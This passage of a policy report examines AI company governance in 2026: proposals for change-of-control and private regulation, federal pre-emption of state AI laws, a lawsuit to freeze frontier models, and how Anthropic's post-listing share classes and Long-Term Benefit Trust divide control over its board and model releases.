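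A bank regulator, however, can check a buyer's capital against detailed rules, while there is no agreed test of who is fit to own an AI model. An official with a lot of discretion could favour political allies, which is a serious worry after the government's disputes with Anthropic. A developer could also run out of money during a slow review.

Requiring approval for a change of owner would also not have covered most of the changes described so far. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, without changing owners. A licence-and-hire deal would not need approval either, unless the law covered the transfer of staff and know-how.

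A narrower rule could keep much of the benefit by requiring developers to give 60 days' notice of a change of control and to keep their existing safety framework in force until a regulator had reviewed any replacement. The regulator would judge the new framework instead of the buyer's character, and the same review could apply when existing owners wanted to weaken the framework. OpenAI has already accepted part of this arrangement, since it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of a change of control.

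### Private regulators

In April 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a government commission license private bodies to write safety standards and inspect developers. Developers would join voluntarily, and those that met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach but did not pass that year.

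This would give a new owner a financial reason to keep the old safeguards. If the buyer in the example deleted the ban on releasing hacking models, the private body could withdraw the developer's certificate, which would end its legal protection. Private bodies could also pay specialists more than most governments do and update their standards faster than a legislature can.

But the bodies would compete for members, and a developer could choose the least demanding one. Ball relies on the commission to prevent this by revoking the licences of negligent bodies. To recognise a weak standard, however, the commission would need the expertise that the private bodies are supposed to supply. It might also hesitate to close a body whose members include the country's largest AI companies.

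The legal protection also has drawbacks. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to attack a hospital and causes $50 million in damage. Today the hospital could try to sue the developer for negligence, but under Ball's proposal it would have to prove something worse, such as recklessness. A company that already expects to win such lawsuits would also have little reason to join.

### Washington against the states

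The state laws would matter much less if federal law overrode them, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that tried to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The order did not repeal any state law, because a president can't do that alone. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

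Congress does have that power. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Illinois law requires less frequent audits. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

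Democrats won control of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Meanwhile, New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. The state has opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

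A federal standard could replace parts of the state laws even without a dispute. Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict on incident reports and audits. SB 53 is easier to override because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A Pentagon contract could therefore, in principle, override part of it.

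### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company it controls.

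The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. They list five practices, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems, and quote the executives' own warnings about catastrophe. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

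The case looks hard to win. Private plaintiffs under this law generally must show that they themselves lost money or property, and most of the harm in the complaint has not happened yet. The companies can also point to SB 53, in which California's legislature recognised the risk of catastrophe and chose to require frameworks and reports instead of banning development. The executives' warnings help show that the danger is foreseeable, but a judge would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to build, without the technical staff that a regulator would have.

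## Anthropic's stock market listing, November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a week after the four nonprofits sued. Anyone can now buy shares, but they do not give public investors control of any board seat. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the vote for the other three.

Anthropic filed its plans confidentially in June, Fortune (2026) reported, and made them public on 26 October. Buyers paid $83 a share, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks running the sale had used their full option to buy extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, or about $93.5 billion. Zinner's *Anthropic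 After the IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separated ownership from control by creating five classes of shares. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the election of three directors.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
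|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | One share, held by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
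| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |

According to Zinner's reading of the final prospectus, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Together they own more than a quarter of the company but have no say in the general vote. If either sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and gain votes, but the buyer would share the same 49.9% of the vote with all the other Class A holders.

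Many founders keep control of their companies after listing them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These results help explain why investors accepted Anthropic's terms, but they don't show that founder control improves returns, because the companies that investors want most can most easily insist on it.

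### The founders' share

The Class F share belongs to a limited liability company called the Founder LLC. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the LLC's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the 50.1%.

The founders would have far fewer votes without this share. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* relayed a report that Dario Amodei owned about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. If they all do so, they will together own about 2%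 of the company but still hold a majority of the general vote.

The listing also gave the founders control of another board seat. Before it, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors with voting preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, according to loops. With their majority, the founders now decide who fills all three seats. The trust kept the four seats it had been entitled to since February.

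### The trust, its directors and the employee vote

One of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. Jay Kreps, the first director it appointed, had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. The trust's other three directors were Reed Hastings, the lead independent director; Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article on KSL from the day after the filing, Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust appointed all of the committee's members to the board.

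The trust also had only four of its five trustees:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* five days before the filing.

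Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined in January, was no longer a trustee. In the filing, Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three subjects well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Stubbs is, however, used to judging technical evidence as a member of JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

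Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit. They must notify the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board before they elect a new trustee. The committee can also put some of the trust's choices to a vote of the employees, who hold the Class E shares.

The founders have some influence over that step. Under Nasdaq's rules, Anthropic is a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, so it doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The employees who would vote also work under the founders. Zinner says that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, which may be this employee vote. If the employees could refuse a candidate for that seat, the trust could be sure of only three directors, the same number as the founders.

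Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but the founders may not be able to start that process alone. A board normally appoints its own committees, so if the trust's directors held all four seats and agreed, they could change who sits on the nominating committee.

The trust agreement was still undisclosed on 22 October, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic has since described some rules in the prospectus, including how trustees choose their successors, but it is unclear whether the company ever published the full agreement. loops also asked for a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. That document could require the trust to choose directors in a particular way.

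### Who would choose the directors in four cases

The counts below assume that the trust can fill all four of its seats.

| Case | Trust | Founders | Class A shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bidder buys every Class A share | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The founders deadlock | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Fewer than three founders remain for 90 days | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| The trust and the founders disagree about a release | 4 | 3 | 0 |

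In the opening example, the buyer of 51 of the company's 100 shares could replace the whole board in a day. A bidder who bought all of Anthropic's Class A shares would hold only 49.9% of the general vote, and so would lose every election to the founders. The bidder could not force a merger either, because a merger would need approval from both the board and a majority of the votes.

The founders' shares are a possible weak point. Lichtenberg writes that co-founders can give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote, which suggests that a founder who sold everything might lose that say. At the offer price, the last 2% of one founder's stake was worth about $400 million. A bidder who persuaded five of the seven founders to sell all their shares might therefore end the Class F share and win three board seats, though the trust would still have the other four.

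Anthropic's directors could also refuse a very generous offer more easily than an ordinary company's directors could. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis explained that directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic can weigh the price against the company's purpose. He contrasted this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, when Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner.

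A deadlock among the founders would give public shareholders much more power. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six split three to three over the election of directors, and Class A shareholders prefer an outside investor's three candidates by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40, and the outside investor's candidates would win all three seats.

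This rule prevents a quarrel from paralysing the company, but it also lets half of the founders hand a decision to public shareholders. In the example, the three who liked the outside candidates could get them elected by refusing to compromise. A bidder would need only a little over half of the Class A votes cast to take advantage of the split.

The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so at least five of the seven must leave first. Class A shareholders would then control the whole general vote, and Anthropic's board would become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. If each group contained one of the three general seats, a hostile investor would need three annual elections to win them all, and would still be one seat short of a majority. The trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders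 to largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

Counting board seats is less useful for working out who would prevail in a dispute over a release. Suppose tests show that a new model can break into power companies' systems, but Dario Amodei decides to release it in a week and the trustees object. According to Popular AI, the filing says the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they couldn't order him to wait. They would have to take their concerns to the directors they elected.

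If all four of those directors agreed with the trustees, they could outvote the other three and halt the release. They could also dismiss Amodei if he refused to obey. But if one of the four sided with him, the release would go ahead unless the trustees replaced that director in time. An employee vote on the replacement could easily take longer than a week.

An empty seat could also decide the outcome, because with only three trust directors the vote might be three to three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break ties if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that rule, Amodei could break a tie over his own decision. The trustees' delay in replacing Kreps was therefore more serious than a delay in filling an ordinary vacancy.

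Bilanz says the trust can block important company decisions. That may be true of some corporate transactions, but the trust has fewer ways to block a model release. The charter that loops examined entitled the trust to advance notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This may not cover a model that customers use through Anthropic's own servers.

The founders could lose this vote and still put great pressure on the trust's directors, because the founders lead the staff, and OpenAI's staff helped defeat that company's board in 2023. Their 50.1% does not let them order a release or amend the charter without the board. If the two sides' positions were reversed, four trust directors could in principle order the release of a model that the founders thought too dangerous.

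### Warnings to investors

Anthropic told investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a shareholder vote, or the election of directors. The company also called its structure "novel" and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from AI. These disclosures will make it hard for investors to claim they were not warned if they later complain that the trust put safety before profit.

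The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic balances profit and purpose. Before it, they needed a stake worth about $19 billion, based on the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Afterward, they needed only $2 million in stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

Mowshowitz was less impressed by what the company told investors about the dangers of AI. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. It also puts AI that helps build better AI at the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but would want any other measures to slow development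 to apply across the industry.

Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so Anthropic's is weak evidence of what its leaders would do in a crisis. But a director who wants to delay a model may now have to answer investors who bought shares after reading that this kind of progress is essential to the business.

### Anthropic's case for the structure

Anthropic argues that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but it trusts the trustees because they have no financial interest in its success. *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company arranged this so that they could balance the public's interests against the shareholders'.

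The founders and the trustees have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to divide power between them. The founders know the technology and chose to build a company around safety, but they have billions of dollars at stake and would be judging their own work. The trustees do not profit from releasing a model, but they depend on other people to tell them what it can do. A sale of the company would need support from both groups, which protects Anthropic well against an unwanted owner, but a model can be released without the approval of both.

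The company also wants to be able to correct mistakes. It told investors that it had planned for the possible end of the trust's special share to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, directors would have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose even if somebody with no commitment to the mission obtained that share. This duty is a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because the new holder would choose the directors who decide what the purpose requires.

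*Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of Anthropic's shares to a fund that could make large donations or give money directly to particular groups of people. That stake was worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could do a great deal of good, but it gives no one more power to stop a release, because Anthropic owns the fund outright and its Class N shares have no general vote. Tying the gift to growth also gives directors a charitable reason to favour growth, as the OpenAI Foundation's warrant does.

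### What outside experts think

Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among "the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen". He also called it "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trust less independent. The concern about independence has weakened somewhat, since only Shah remains of the original five, but the later trustees come from a line of succession that began with those Anthropic's board chose.

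In a November podcast, Frazier also discussed the filing with Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who had applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) summarises their topics, including what would make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit. Tallarita had earlier doubted that company rules alone could control catastrophic risks. The new share classes don't remove the grounds for that doubt, because they determine who elects the directors, but Anthropic still depends on staff who own stock and on companies that supply its computers.

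Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The restricted release of Mythos Preview was a milder test because it was brief and came before the listing. Experts also told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society.

### Spending commitments and suppliers who own shares

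Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) highlighted the $417 billion in future leases listed in the October filing. About $70.7 billion of the total falls due in the year after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, so a full year at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the payments due.

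The listing makes it easier for Anthropic to afford a short delay in releasing a model. Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales after fees. If the board held back a model for three months and Anthropic lost a fifth of a quarter's revenue, or about $3.4 billion, the proceeds would cover the loss many times over. But Anthropic has ordered computing power years in advance, so it needs its revenue to keep growing quickly. If the board repeatedly delayed the company's best models, Anthropic could have too few customers to cover the cost of data centres it had to pay for.

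Some of Anthropic's creditors and suppliers are now also its shareholders. The seven buyers in the private sale were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All seven received Class N shares, which carry no general vote.

They have more influence through their contracts:

- Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. After Google bought $10 billion of stock in the private sale, another $10 billion of its financing remained available under certain conditions.
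- AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips. It paid half of this at the listing, and the rest still depends on reaching those milestones.
- Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent. Interest on these loans, worth up to $42 billion, is 9% and adds to the debt instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

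Revenue targets could affect a release decision even if no one at Google mentioned safety. If holding back a model made Anthropic miss a target, it could lose sales and access to funding at the same time. The private sale reduced this risk a little, because Anthropic received $12.5 billion from Google and AMD that it would otherwise have had to wait for or qualify for. Zinner cautions that these contractual rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

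Anthropic depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023, because it buys computing power from several companies. Google's position is the most complicated, since it owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it through Google DeepMind. A delay at Anthropic could reduce the value of Google's stake while helping Google sell its own models.
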